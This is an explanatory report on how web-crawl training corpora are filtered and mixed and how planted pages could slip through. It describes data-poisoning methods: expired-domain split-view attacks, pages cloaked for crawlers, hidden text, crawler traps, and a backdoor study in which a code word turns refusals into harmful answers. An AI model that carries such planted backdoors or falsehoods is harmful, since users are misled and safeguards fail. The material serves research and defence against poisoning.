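"Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer", which introduced the C4 dataset, reports that most of the text in the WET files was menus, error messages, gibberish and repeats rather than natural language. C4's simple filtering rules kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. They also removed any page that contained the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), or a word from a list of obscenities. A slogan without end punctuation is therefore cut while the rest of its page stays, but one obscene word in a comment can remove the entire page.

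Penedo and colleagues tested these rules separately five years later. The punctuation rule did the most for a model's scores but removed about 30 percent of all tokens. The curly-bracket rule removed 2.8 percent and a rule about word length 4.3 percent. They kept every C4 rule they had tested except the one on punctuation, and looked for gentler replacements. To find them, they measured more than 50 properties of a better and a worse set of web pages and set thresholds where the two sets differed. In the end they added three rules, which drop a document if

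- at most 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation (10.1 percent of tokens removed),
- at least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines (12.5 percent removed), or
- at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.7 percent removed).

Together these rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens. Another widely used set comes from Gopher, a 2021 language model. Its rules require a minimum number of words, a normal average word length and enough common words, and they limit bullet points and ellipses. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for phones, still uses rules of this type.

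For Dolma 3, checks on web addresses, language identification and rules about the form of the text cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. The last of these steps comes from *MADLAD-400* (2023), which counts a sentence as questionable if it is in the wrong language for its page, is shorter than 20 or longer than 500 characters, or matches a list of suspicious patterns. MADLAD-400 rejects a document when more than 20 percent of its sentences are questionable. Such rules reject a page of random characters, but a page of 50 sentences can contain ten questionable ones and pass.

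Dropping a whole document also discards its usable text, so some developers now prefer to remove only the bad lines. In tests by Gowtham and colleagues, standard rules for filtering whole documents reduced the English text of one sample from 42.4 to 23.4 billion tokens. When the researchers applied some of those rules to individual lines instead, 27.2 billion tokens remained and the model trained on them scored higher. With line-level filtering, a planted line of obvious spam is more likely to be removed on its own, leaving the rest of the page in place.

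### Deduplication

Developers remove repeated text because a model learns more per token from varied text and is less likely to memorise passages. Repeats are common in the archive. *Dolma* (2024) reports that keeping only one capture of each address removed 53.2 percent of documents during the construction of the first Dolma corpus.

The simplest way to remove duplicates is to look for exact copies. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each document's text and keeps only one document per hash. In Dolma 3, this removed 67 percent of the documents that had passed the rules about form.

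To find near-copies, many developers use a method called MinHash. In FineWeb's version, the software lists every sequence of five consecutive words in a document. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. Comparing every pair directly would take too long, so the software gives each document 112 numbers, calculated so that two documents agree on any one of them with probability *s*. It sorts the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two documents as duplicates if they agree on a whole group. The probability of this is

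*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

The software almost always finds pairs with a similarity of 0.9. It finds 77 percent of pairs at 0.75 and only 5 percent at 0.5.

If the manufacturer publishes the same article about its prize on 1,000 sites, the similarity between copies is close to 1 and the software keeps one. If two versions differ in every tenth word, each different word changes the five sequences that contain it, so half of the sequences in one version do not occur in the other. The similarity falls to one third, and the software has a 0.2 percent chance of matching the pair.

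Very large numbers of light variants are riskier for a manipulator than this suggests, because FineWeb's software links matches into chains. If A matches B and B matches C, only one of the three survives. Among 1,000 variants that differ to this degree, each would match about two others by chance, which could be enough to link most of them. Versions written from scratch share almost no five-word sequences, so MinHash treats them as unrelated documents.

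Semantic deduplication, which compares the meanings of texts, could find such rewordings. Li, Fang and colleagues tested whether it would improve their model's scores. The model scored 27.1 with it and 27.5 without it, and they did not adopt it. They did not test how well it would work against a campaign of reworded messages.

When removing duplicates, the range of crawls searched matters as much as the search method. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 crawls, which cut 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but hardly improved the models. In a crawl from 2013, they found that the tenth of the text that had survived was worse than the nine tenths they had removed, with more advertising and more lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online for years and appear in many crawls, so text without a later copy is more often junk. The researchers then deduplicated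 each crawl separately and kept 20 trillion tokens.

As a result, FineWeb can contain an unchanged page up to 96 times, once for each crawl. A manipulator can get more repetition by leaving one page online for years than by posting 1,000 copies in a single month.

Dolma 3 was deduplicated across crawls, first by deleting exact copies and then by deleting near-copies, which removed another 23 percent of documents. The most recent version of each text was kept. If a site owner inserts a false sentence into an old article and CCBot fetches the article again, the corpus may therefore contain the altered version instead of the original. A later correction can replace a false version in the same way.

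Comparing whole documents does not catch a message pasted under many different articles, because the articles differ. The Dolma 3 pipeline therefore also searched for repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, about 80 English words, and removed 14 percent of the remaining text. Pasted comments shorter than that normally stay, and longer ones may survive more than once because the pipeline searched 57 parts of the corpus separately and kept at least one copy in each. The pipeline for the first Dolma corpus was stricter with short messages. It deleted paragraphs that exactly repeated earlier ones, mainly to remove boilerplate such as authors' bylines, which would also remove a short comment that formed its own paragraph.

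### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier estimates how much a document resembles text that the developer considers good. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and WebText as examples of good text, according to Penedo and colleagues. WebText consists of pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, so Reddit users' votes helped determine which web pages the model learned from.

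Li, Fang and colleagues compared two sets of positive examples for training a quality classifier. One approximated the set used for GPT-3. The newer one combined instructions and answers from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were ordinary web pages. The researchers kept the 10 percent of documents that the classifier scored highest. A language model trained on documents selected with the newer examples scored 41.0, against 37.5 with the approximation of GPT-3's.

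Their classifier is a fastText model, which is small enough to score billions of pages. It looks only at words and pairs of neighbouring words. For two classes, its calculation amounts to

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*f*ᵢ)

where *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are the words and pairs in the document, *w* is the weight that training gave to each, and *p* is the estimated probability that the document belongs with the good examples. The score is thus an average of one number per word or pair. DCLM's threshold lies at a *p* of only 0.018, according to Gowtham and colleagues. A page can pass without looking much like the examples, as long as it looks more like them than most of the web does.

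To select the pages in FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They trained a smaller classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37 percent on MMLU, compared with 33 percent for one trained on FineWeb. The classifier tends to rate pages about education, history, culture and politics higher than pages about business, entertainment and travel. It would probably reject a page advertising a kettle but could give a high score to a slanted essay on the history of a war.

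In Dolma 3, high-scoring pages are also repeated. Its makers sorted the deduplicated pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, and decided how often to use each group. In one example, they discard the lowest-scoring 40 percent of a topic and use the top 5 percent seven times. A manipulator whose text scores in the top group would get back some of the repetition that deduplication removed.

Links play little part in these choices. Li, Fang and colleagues also tried keeping only the top 20 percent of pages by PageRank, and the resulting model did worse than one trained without that filter. So although a high rank helps a site get its pages into the crawl, it may not help those pages get selected for training.

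### Why a false page can pass

No step in these pipelines checks a claim against another source or finds out why somebody published it. If a 900-word post names Lyon instead of Paris as the capital of France, one word and two word pairs change out of the about 1,800 terms that fastText averages. The score hardly changes, and it could even go up. The change also makes no difference to the rules about form, because "Lyon" is a normal word in a normal sentence.

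The average also protects short insertions. A 30-word comment makes up about 3 percent of the text on a page with a 900-word article, so whether both stay depends largely on the quality of the article, even when the comment is much better or worse.

Gibberish is harder to get past the filters than fluent propaganda, because a page full of it lacks common words, has odd word lengths and scores badly with a classifier. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce nonsense would therefore need to hide the nonsense among ordinary sentences.

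Well-written pages are somewhat more likely to be accurate. Scam pages often read badly, and careful explanations are more often right than lists of keywords. A model as large as Llama 3 may also give a low rating to a page with an obvious error. But Penedo and colleagues had it rate pages for educational value at school level, and the small classifier that screened the corpus only imitates those ratings. Neither model is likely to have information about a new product or an obscure person.

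Developers are also unlikely to notice the problem while tuning a pipeline, because they choose rules and thresholds by training small models and comparing their scores on tests such as MMLU. The models score just as well on these tests whether the filter admits or rejects a page about an invented kettle prize. All this follows from what the filters compute, and it does not show how often planted text gets through in practice.

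### Rewriting by a language model

In some newer pipelines, a language model rewrites pages before another model trains on them. It takes a page or passage that has usually passed the filters already and restates the content in a more useful form, such as a clear explanation or a question with its answer. Developers do this to get more good text from a limited supply and to teach models particular skills.

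The makers of Olmo 3 used text rewritten by language models in midtraining, a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training. They had the model Qwen3 rewrite mathematical pages selected from Common Crawl, which produced 5.6 billion tokens. In a test run, this text raised a model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 18.5 points. They also used questions and answers from Nemotron-CC, a corpus of Common Crawl pages reworked by language models. They left out four other kinds of rewritten text from that corpus, which did worse than natural web pages in their tests.

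Rewriting discards wording more than content. It may therefore remove an unusual string of words that a manipulator planted as a trigger, but a claim is more likely to survive because the rewrite is supposed to preserve it. Rewriting may even make the claim seem more authoritative. For another dataset, Olmo 3 used a language model to turn Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. If the model treats a false comment as true, the falsehood can become the correct answer to a question, without the username or replies that might have made a human reader suspicious.

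Rewritten versions of one page also differ in wording, so a filter that removes near-copies may keep them all. However, the rewriting model may correct a claim that conflicts with what it learned in training. It is much more likely to correct a false claim about a well-known fact, such as the capital of France, than one about a new product, such as an award it supposedly won.

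## How much of a model's training data comes from Common Crawl

Developers decide how much of a model's training data comes from filtered Common Crawl pages and how much comes from books, code, Wikipedia and other sources. Some corpora consist entirely of Common Crawl pages, while a large Microsoft model from 2026 gets less than half of its text from them. Most leading companies don't publish a figure.

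### GPT-3 and its two percentages

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives a full breakdown of GPT-3's training data. OpenAI took 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly crawls between 2016 and 2019 and filtered it down to 570 gigabytes. It added two collections of books, the English Wikipedia, and WebText2, a larger version of the WebText collection of pages linked on Reddit.

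| Source | Available tokens | Share of available tokens | Mixture weight | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The mixture weight is the share of the tokens seen in training that comes from one source. It determines how often training uses each piece of text. If a source has *N* tokens and a weight of *w* in a training run of *T* tokens, then on average

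passes = *w* × *T* / *N*

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Common Crawl made up 60 percent of these, or 180 billion tokens, which is 0.44 passes through the 410 billion tokens in the Common Crawl dataset. The same calculation gives 3.0 passes for Wikipedia. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists 3.4, presumably because OpenAI used unrounded figures. For WebText2, the calculation gives about 3.5 passes, but the paper lists 2.9. Rounding can't explain that difference, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.

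Common Crawl made up 82 percent of the text OpenAI prepared for GPT-3 but only 60 percent of the text it used in training. Writers quote both figures as Common Crawl's share, but the lower one better measures its influence on the model. OpenAI set the training proportions by its own view of quality, repeating the sources it considered better and accepting that the model would slightly memorise them.

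A page in the filtered Common Crawl text therefore had a little less than an even chance of being used in training. A planted blog post of 1,200 tokens would have contributed about 530 tokens on average. The same amount of text in a Wikipedia article would have contributed about 4,100, nearly eight times as much, although Wikipedia's editors might have removed it before OpenAI made its copy. A page that Reddit users had voted into WebText2 counted between six and seven times as much as an ordinary crawled page.

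### Later models and corpora

Common Crawl remained the usual starting point for training data after GPT-3. In a study for Mozilla, Baack examined 47 language models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 of them (64 percent) used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The true number may be higher, because several developers had disclosed nothing. His count does not measure how much of each model's text came from Common Crawl.

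Published mixtures can understate how much of a model's training data comes from Common Crawl, because Common Crawl text often appears under another name. In LLaMA (early 2023), Meta gave Common Crawl a weight of 67 percent and C4 another 15 percent. C4 is itself made of pages from a single Common Crawl crawl, so the total is 82 percent. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) compares seven mixtures of open data. One of them uses all seven parts of a corpus modelled on LLaMA's, and is 52.2 percent Common Crawl and 26.7 percent C4, or 78.9 percent altogether.

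*OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a more recent, small model that outsiders can audit in full. Its developers took roughly 80 percent of the training text from DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, both made entirely from Common Crawl. They also used a mathematics collection that is about 27 percent OpenWebMath, another Common Crawl extract. Unlike OpenAI, they sampled each source in proportion to its size, so training made the same 0.89 passes over every source and no document appeared twice. A planted web page in such a mixture gets the same weight in training as any other text of the same length.

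The known figure for Dolma 3 is that about 97 percent of the documents available for the corpus came from Common Crawl. Common Crawl's share of the tokens can be much lower, because a scientific paper is far longer than a typical web page. If the other 3 percent of documents were ten times as long as the web pages on average, Common Crawl's share of the tokens would be 76 percent before the developers applied any weights.

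Developers who avoid copyrighted text use much less of Common Crawl. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text and a model, Comma, trained on it. The last stage of training used 37.7 billion tokens of the developers' best text, of which 11.6 percent came from Common Crawl pages with a Creative Commons licence. The developers used only 30 percent of these pages but repeated their open-access books twice.

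The table lists these figures alongside those for MAI-Base-1, the pretrained model described in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). The percentages measure different things, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Model or corpus | From Common Crawl | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 60% | Mixture weight |
| LLaMA | 67%, plus 15% through C4 | Mixture weight |
| Full mixture in *SlimPajama-DC* | 52%, plus 27% through C4 | Mixture weight |
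| DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb | 100% | Documents and tokens |
| Dolma 3 | 97% | Available documents |
| *OPEN-1B* | About 80%, plus some mathematics | Mixture weight |
| Comma, last stage | 12% | Mixture weight |
| MAI-Base-1 | About 11% | Web pages after deduplication |

### Microsoft's mixture

Microsoft has given the most detailed recent figures of any large company, but they don't include Common Crawl's share of the tokens. It trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens, a hundred times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Code made up 54.6 percent of MAI-Base-1's training tokens, science and engineering text 15.8 percent, general web text 14.9 percent and mathematics 5.4 percent. The rest came from PDFs, books, journals and text in other languages.

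The web pages in this mixture came from two crawls. Microsoft's own crawler had collected about 1.2 trillion pages, of which 190 billion remained after the company removed blocked sites and duplicates. Microsoft also took about 300 billion captures from Common Crawl, kept the latest one for each address, and ended up with 24.2 billion pages, about 11 percent of what remained from both crawls.

Common Crawl's share was much higher among the pages that passed Microsoft's quality filters. The filters left 2.8 billion general English pages from Common Crawl and 4.6 billion from Microsoft's own crawl, so 38 percent came from Common Crawl. Even if all 24.2 billion Common Crawl pages were in English, about 12 percent of them passed, compared with 6 percent of the English pages from Microsoft's crawl. Microsoft AI does not explain the difference, but it is consistent with what Common Crawl's director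 told Baack, that a crawl ten times as large would bring back more junk.

These counts allow only a rough estimate of the tokens. If the two crawls' English pages are equally long and make up the general web text, Common Crawl supplied 38 percent of that text. General web text is 14.9 percent of the training tokens, so this comes to nearly 6 percent of the total. Common Crawl also supplied some of the science, mathematics and foreign-language text. Even if it had supplied all the text in these categories and all the general web text, its share would be about 38 percent, plus a few points for web pages that Microsoft counts as code, so GPT-3's 60 percent is far too high for this model.

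Microsoft chose to use less web text. It had 8.1 trillion tokens of general web text and used each one 0.55 times on average, so it had not run out. To find a good mixture, its researchers trained several thousand small models on different combinations of sources and measured how well each model predicted text kept out of training. The subjects they cared about included mathematics, science and code. On a set of graduate-level physics questions, for example, adding general web pages made little difference, while adding PDFs and mathematical pages helped. A company that wanted a model for casual conversation might have chosen a different mixture.

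A planted page on a general subject would have had about as many passes in MAI-Base-1 as in GPT-3 (0.55 against 0.44), but would have made up a far smaller fraction of the training text. Microsoft used its mathematical text 5.28 times on average, so a page that its classifiers put in that category could be used almost ten times as often as an ordinary web page. However, those classifiers select educational pages and would probably reject an advertisement with a few equations in it. Microsoft used only about one in 17 pages of general text in other languages (0.06 passes).

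After pretraining, Microsoft trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, of which 55 percent were code and 35 percent were science and mathematics. General web pages and all other sources made up the remaining 10 percent. Text planted on an ordinary web page was therefore less likely to appear in this later stage.

Some recent evidence, however, favors using more of the raw crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered subsets of the same sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the unfiltered text, provided they were trained for long enough. Filtering left less text, so a model trained for the same number of steps had to repeat it more often. The largest samples had about 10 billion tokens, while a commercial corpus has trillions. If the result held at that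 scale, developers would have a reason to filter less, which would let more planted pages through.

### What the EU summaries reveal

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

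Companies were slow to comply. In December 2025 the advocacy group Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that it had not seen one meaningful summary, although OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released new models. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, has since collected 80 summaries on its *GPAI Training Transparency* page, which also lists 46 other models that the lab believes should have one.

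The summaries show that leading companies still use Common Crawl. It is the only large public dataset that OpenAI names in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and OpenAI said the same about GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists Common Crawl along with specialised datasets from platforms such as GitHub. Other companies disclose less. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) mentions "publicly available sources from the Internet" but names no dataset, so it doesn't show whether xAI used Common Crawl.

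None of these three companies' summaries gives Common Crawl's share, and the official form doesn't require it. Kieran Maynard, who compiles the summaries into a database, points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that providers state whether they used a type of source but not how much of it. For the total amount of text, they tick one of three boxes, the largest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Nobody audits the answers. Maynard is wrong, however, that the form requires no dataset names. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must list all large public datasets.

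The AI Accountability Lab found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most providers that name Common Crawl don't say which monthly crawls they used. So an investigator who finds a planted page in the August 2026 crawl, for example, can't tell from such a provider's summary whether its model was trained on that crawl. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. It gave its best grades mostly to small or public developers, such as the Swiss AI Initiative. According to Maynard, the initiative used public datasets for its Apertus model and states that it ran no crawler of its own.

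Outsiders have also tried to infer the mixtures. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) does this by examining tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer learns its vocabulary from a sample of text, and the order in which it learned its word pieces shows which combinations of letters were common in that sample. From this order, the paper estimates that 62.6 percent of the sample for GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code and that 39 percent of the sample for GPT-4o's was not in English. A developer may train the tokenizer and the model on different mixtures, so these figures are uncertain for the models themselves. The method also can't reveal Common Crawl's share, because a page has the same words whichever crawler fetched it.

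### Private crawls

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft all run their own crawlers, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot. A manipulator who fails to get a page into Common Crawl may therefore still reach these companies' models, and research on Common Crawl covers only part of their training data.

Findings about how Common Crawl selects pages are the least applicable to Microsoft's crawl. Common Crawl's budgets depend on harmonic centrality and on a small organisation's limited capacity. Microsoft mentions a step for finding and selecting pages but doesn't describe its rules. Its crawl has 1.2 trillion pages, about 12 times the number of distinct addresses it took from Common Crawl, so it probably contains many more pages from obscure sites. A limit of 1,000 pages for a new domain, for example, may not apply there.

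Site owners can also use robots.txt to admit one crawler and bar another. But OpenAI says it takes steps to apply a site's instructions for GPTBot to public web datasets too. If it does this with Common Crawl, a newspaper that bars only GPTBot may disappear from OpenAI's copy of the archive, even though CCBot had permission to collect its articles. Since reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, this filtering probably removes more reliable reporting than false claims. OpenAI's agreements with publishers, some of which include access to the publishers' archives, may make up for part of the loss.

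A private crawl can also be more recent than the archive that a developer downloads. OpenAI says the crawling period for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in early September, ended in May 2026, so a false page could have gone from the web into a finished model in about four months. The period began in March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. The earliest pages must therefore have come from someone else's collection, unless the date refers to when the pages were written.

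Findings about filters carry over better. Microsoft AI put Common Crawl and its own crawl through the same pipeline, and most of its tools are familiar from open corpora. They include trafilatura, MinHash and Gopher's rules. Three additional steps would make some kinds of manipulation harder:

- Microsoft reduces pages to their most frequent words in order to find those made from a shared template, so a site that generates thousands of pages by swapping product names would lose most of them.
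- It removes domains on which staff found a great deal of AI-generated text. This would affect anyone who used a chatbot to write false articles in bulk, provided that the staff noticed the site.
- It scores each page for several qualities, including factual accuracy. The scoring model works from a numerical summary of the page's meaning, so it might recognise the style of an unreliable site but can't check a claim.

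Results about training itself should carry over almost fully, because a model learns from a page's tokens in the same way whether CCBot or GPTBot fetched it. An experiment that measures how a given number of planted documents changes a model therefore applies to both crawlers' data, as long as the documents are similar and appear equally often.

Anyone can look up an address in Common Crawl's index and read the text that CCBot stored, but outsiders can't check companies' private crawls this way. The EU asks companies to list the most relevant domains from those crawls on its form, but the AI Accountability Lab found that no company had named specific websites. OpenAI, for instance, lists only categories such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals". A false page that is missing from Common Crawl may therefore still have reached a model through a private crawl.

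## Manipulation through sites the manipulator controls

Website owners can publish what they like and leave it up for years without a moderator taking it down. They also decide what their server sends to each visitor, including CCBot. But a new site has few links from other sites, and under Common Crawl's 2022 limits its domain could supply at most 1,000 pages to a crawl. A manipulator who wants more than that has to register many domains or buy one that other sites already link to.

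### New sites

Stories about a new web page "poisoning" a chatbot are often about web search rather than training data. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes writing a made-up article for a personal website about which tech journalists are best at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating it. According to Common Crawl, its July 2026 crawl alone ran from 7 to 25 July, so the chatbots must have found the article through web search.

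Sites built to spread a message get into Common Crawl's archive. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) describes an audit that found pages there from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian propaganda sites.

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *PermaFrost-Attack*, describe a stealthier plan. The manipulator sets up many small sites and spreads the planted text thinly across them, so no single page looks suspicious. Crawlers collect the pages, developers include them in a corpus, and a model trained on the corpus learns something that stays dormant until a particular prompt triggers it. One of their examples is a paragraph arguing that countries in political deadlock have sometimes restored order by concentrating power in a transitional authority. When a user later asks how a nation can get past gridlock, the model suggests concentrated executive control.

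Such a paragraph is fluent enough to pass the usual filters, but the other text in the corpus about democracy and deadlock would dilute its effect.

Kumar and colleagues tested something much simpler. They took six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, most of which other developers had already trained as assistants, and trained each one further on up to 24,000 examples arranged in pairs. Each pair contained a harmful request followed by a refusal, and the same request with an artificial code word followed by a harmful answer. The researchers acknowledge that they did not simulate crawling, deduplication, filtering or large-scale retraining, so their paper provides no evidence that text from such sites gets into a real crawl or corpus.

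Even this direct method had only a weak effect on the models' answers. The table shows the share of test prompts where adding the code word changed the outcome.

| Model | Refusal became a harmful answer | Harmful answer became a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 21.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 24.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 21.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 18.2% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill, 8B | 12% | 15% |
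| Phi-4, 14B | 24.2% | 18.2% |

The backdoor was supposed to turn refusals into harmful answers, but in three of the six models the opposite happened more often. The percentages all fit a test of 33 prompts per model, which would mean the code word had the intended effect 40 times and the reverse effect 39 times across the six models. The software also chose words partly at random, so a model could refuse a request once and answer it the next time even without the code word. The result may be weak because the researchers put the code word at the start of the prompt in training but at random positions in the test.

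Kumar and colleagues call the reverse case rare and attribute it to inconsistent training data. They reasonably argue that a backdoor is a serious threat even if it works only some of the time, but their figures don't show that the code word had any effect beyond chance.

They also state that developers cannot rely on safety training to remove this kind of poison. Their experiment can't show whether this is true, because they poisoned the assistants after safety training, whereas text planted on the web would poison a model before it.

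Much of the paper proposes a way to detect backdoors from a model's internal computations. A model processes a prompt in layers, and the researchers measured how much its prediction of the next token changed from one layer to the next. The size of these changes dropped sharply partway through the layers when a model refused, and varied more smoothly when it gave a harmful answer. However, the drop accompanied refusals whether or not the code word was present, so the measurement distinguishes a refusal from an answer but doesn't by itself identify a poisoned model.

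A manipulator who used many small sites would also face the same obstacles as with any new domain. The crawler may never visit the sites, and deduplication removes copies of the same text.

### Split-view poisoning

If the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, the registration expires and anyone can register the name. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this gives outsiders control over part of some well-known image datasets.

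LAION-400M, for example, is a list of web addresses and captions for about 408 million images. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, where they may have changed since the list was compiled. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this gap "split-view poisoning". Someone who buys an expired domain on the list can replace its images, but not the captions, which are part of the list.

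Expired domains hosted 0.71 percent of the images in LAION-400M, 1.51 percent in COYO-700M, a similar dataset, and 6.48 percent in PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs from 2010. Not all of those domains were for sale, but an attacker didn't need many. For $60 a year, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out in August 2022, 0.1 percent of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000.

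The researchers bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but their server returned an error each time instead of an image. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone else had used the attack and found none.

To test the effect on a model, the researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 images with that word in the caption on domains they could have bought. They replaced all 1,000, which made up 0.00025 percent of the dataset, with one unrelated image and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The model gave the unrelated image the planted label in 60 percent of cases. In a second test, they targeted harmless images and got a safety filter to flag about 90 percent of them as sexual or otherwise unsafe.

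### What a bought domain offers in Common Crawl

Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so the same swap doesn't work on it. A developer who downloads the August 2022 crawl today gets the text that CCBot received that month, and a new owner of the domain can't change it. LAION's captions came from pages in Common Crawl and stayed as they were, but each user had to fetch the images again because CCBot doesn't collect them.

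In an appendix on Common Crawl, Carlini and colleagues explain that someone who buys a domain from an earlier crawl can put new text on it, which CCBot will then collect. No moderator will revert the text, so it can appear in every later crawl for as long as the buyer keeps the domain. The buyer can also add links that lead the crawler to other new sites. The researchers did not carry out this attack, for ethical reasons.

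They probably overstate how reliable the attack would be. They describe each archive as a complete re-crawl of the internet and write that an attacker could inject "arbitrarily many pages". But each crawl is a limited sample, so someone who buys a domain can't be sure that CCBot will return or how much it will take.

A purchased domain starts in a better position than a new one. Other sites' links to it stay in place until somebody removes them, so its rank may give it a limit well above 1,000 pages. It may also have a clean history, so a blocklist compiled earlier would not include it. Finding candidates is cheap because Common Crawl publishes an index of its pages. Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of the index for 84 cents.

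The advantage probably fades if the domain stays offline for long. The researchers noticed that domains that had failed in several consecutive crawls seemed to get a lower priority, which fits Common Crawl's penalty for pages that were missing at the last visit. Some domains the researchers had owned since December 2020 received little crawler traffic over three years. But the server for these domains deliberately returned errors, so this doesn't show how CCBot would treat a working domain that someone bought.

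A buyer can also keep old text out of some corpora. If the buyer puts new text at the address of an old article and CCBot fetches it, a developer who keeps only the latest capture of each address, as Microsoft did, will get the new text instead of the original.

Carlini and colleagues also calculated what share of a dataset one megabyte of planted text would make up. A megabyte is roughly 180 blog posts of 900 words, well within the limit for a single new domain. It would be one part in 400 million of a whole crawl. CC-100, a multilingual dataset taken from Common Crawl, is much smaller. If the megabyte passed its filters, it would make up one part in 83,000 of the English text and 9.1 percent of the text in Oromo, a language spoken in Ethiopia and Kenya. A manipulator targeting a language with so little text would not need an expired domain or a link farm.

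### Pages made for crawlers

A site can send a crawler different text from what its readers see. CCBot gives its real name in every request, so a web server can recognise it and send it a special version of the page. Carlini and colleagues write that dataset users have to trust, among other things, that a site sends everyone the same content.

An owner can do something similar without programming the server by using the stylesheet to hide a paragraph from visitors. CCBot ignores stylesheets, so it still collects the paragraph. Some text extractors may drop it, but a developer who uses Common Crawl's ready-made plain text might still get it.

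Visitors to such a page never see the hidden text, so they have no reason to complain about it. An investigator can still find it by looking up the address in Common Crawl's archive and comparing the stored copy with what a browser shows. A difference isn't proof of manipulation, since the owner may have edited the page since the crawl.

Many site owners already single out CCBot to block it. Among the 1,000 most popular sites, it is the most widely blocked crawler, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Other owners have begun to serve junk to unwanted crawlers. Some of the junk only wastes the crawler's time, and some is meant to damage the model trained on it.

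### Traps that waste a crawler's time

Nepenthes, a free program that a pseudonymous coder released in January 2025, is the best-known trap. It generates pages that link only to more such pages, so a crawler that follows the links never reaches an end. According to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, it is meant to waste the crawlers' time and computing power. Hackaday's *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes* (2025) explains that the pages load slowly on purpose, which also spares the owner's server.

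Nepenthes can also fill its pages with nonsense from a Markov generator, a program that picks each word from those that followed the previous word or words in some sample text. Short stretches look natural, but the whole means nothing. Nepenthes's creator hoped to raise the cost of training and perhaps speed up model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when developers train models on other models' output. In *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, he told Ars Technica that he wanted to fight back "even if it's not successful". Iocaine, a program inspired by Nepenthes, produces similar nonsense with very little computation. The technology news site LWN points out that a person would soon leave such a page, but a crawler keeps downloading until it reaches some limit.

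In March 2025, the internet company Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an AI crawler ignoring a site's rules, it adds invisible links that lead to a series of pages written by a language model. According to Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025), these pages waste the crawler's resources and help to identify it, since no human would follow the links. To avoid spreading misinformation, Cloudflare based the pages on real scientific facts unrelated to the protected site, so a model trained on them would mostly learn scientific facts. Cloudflare still offered the service in August 2026.

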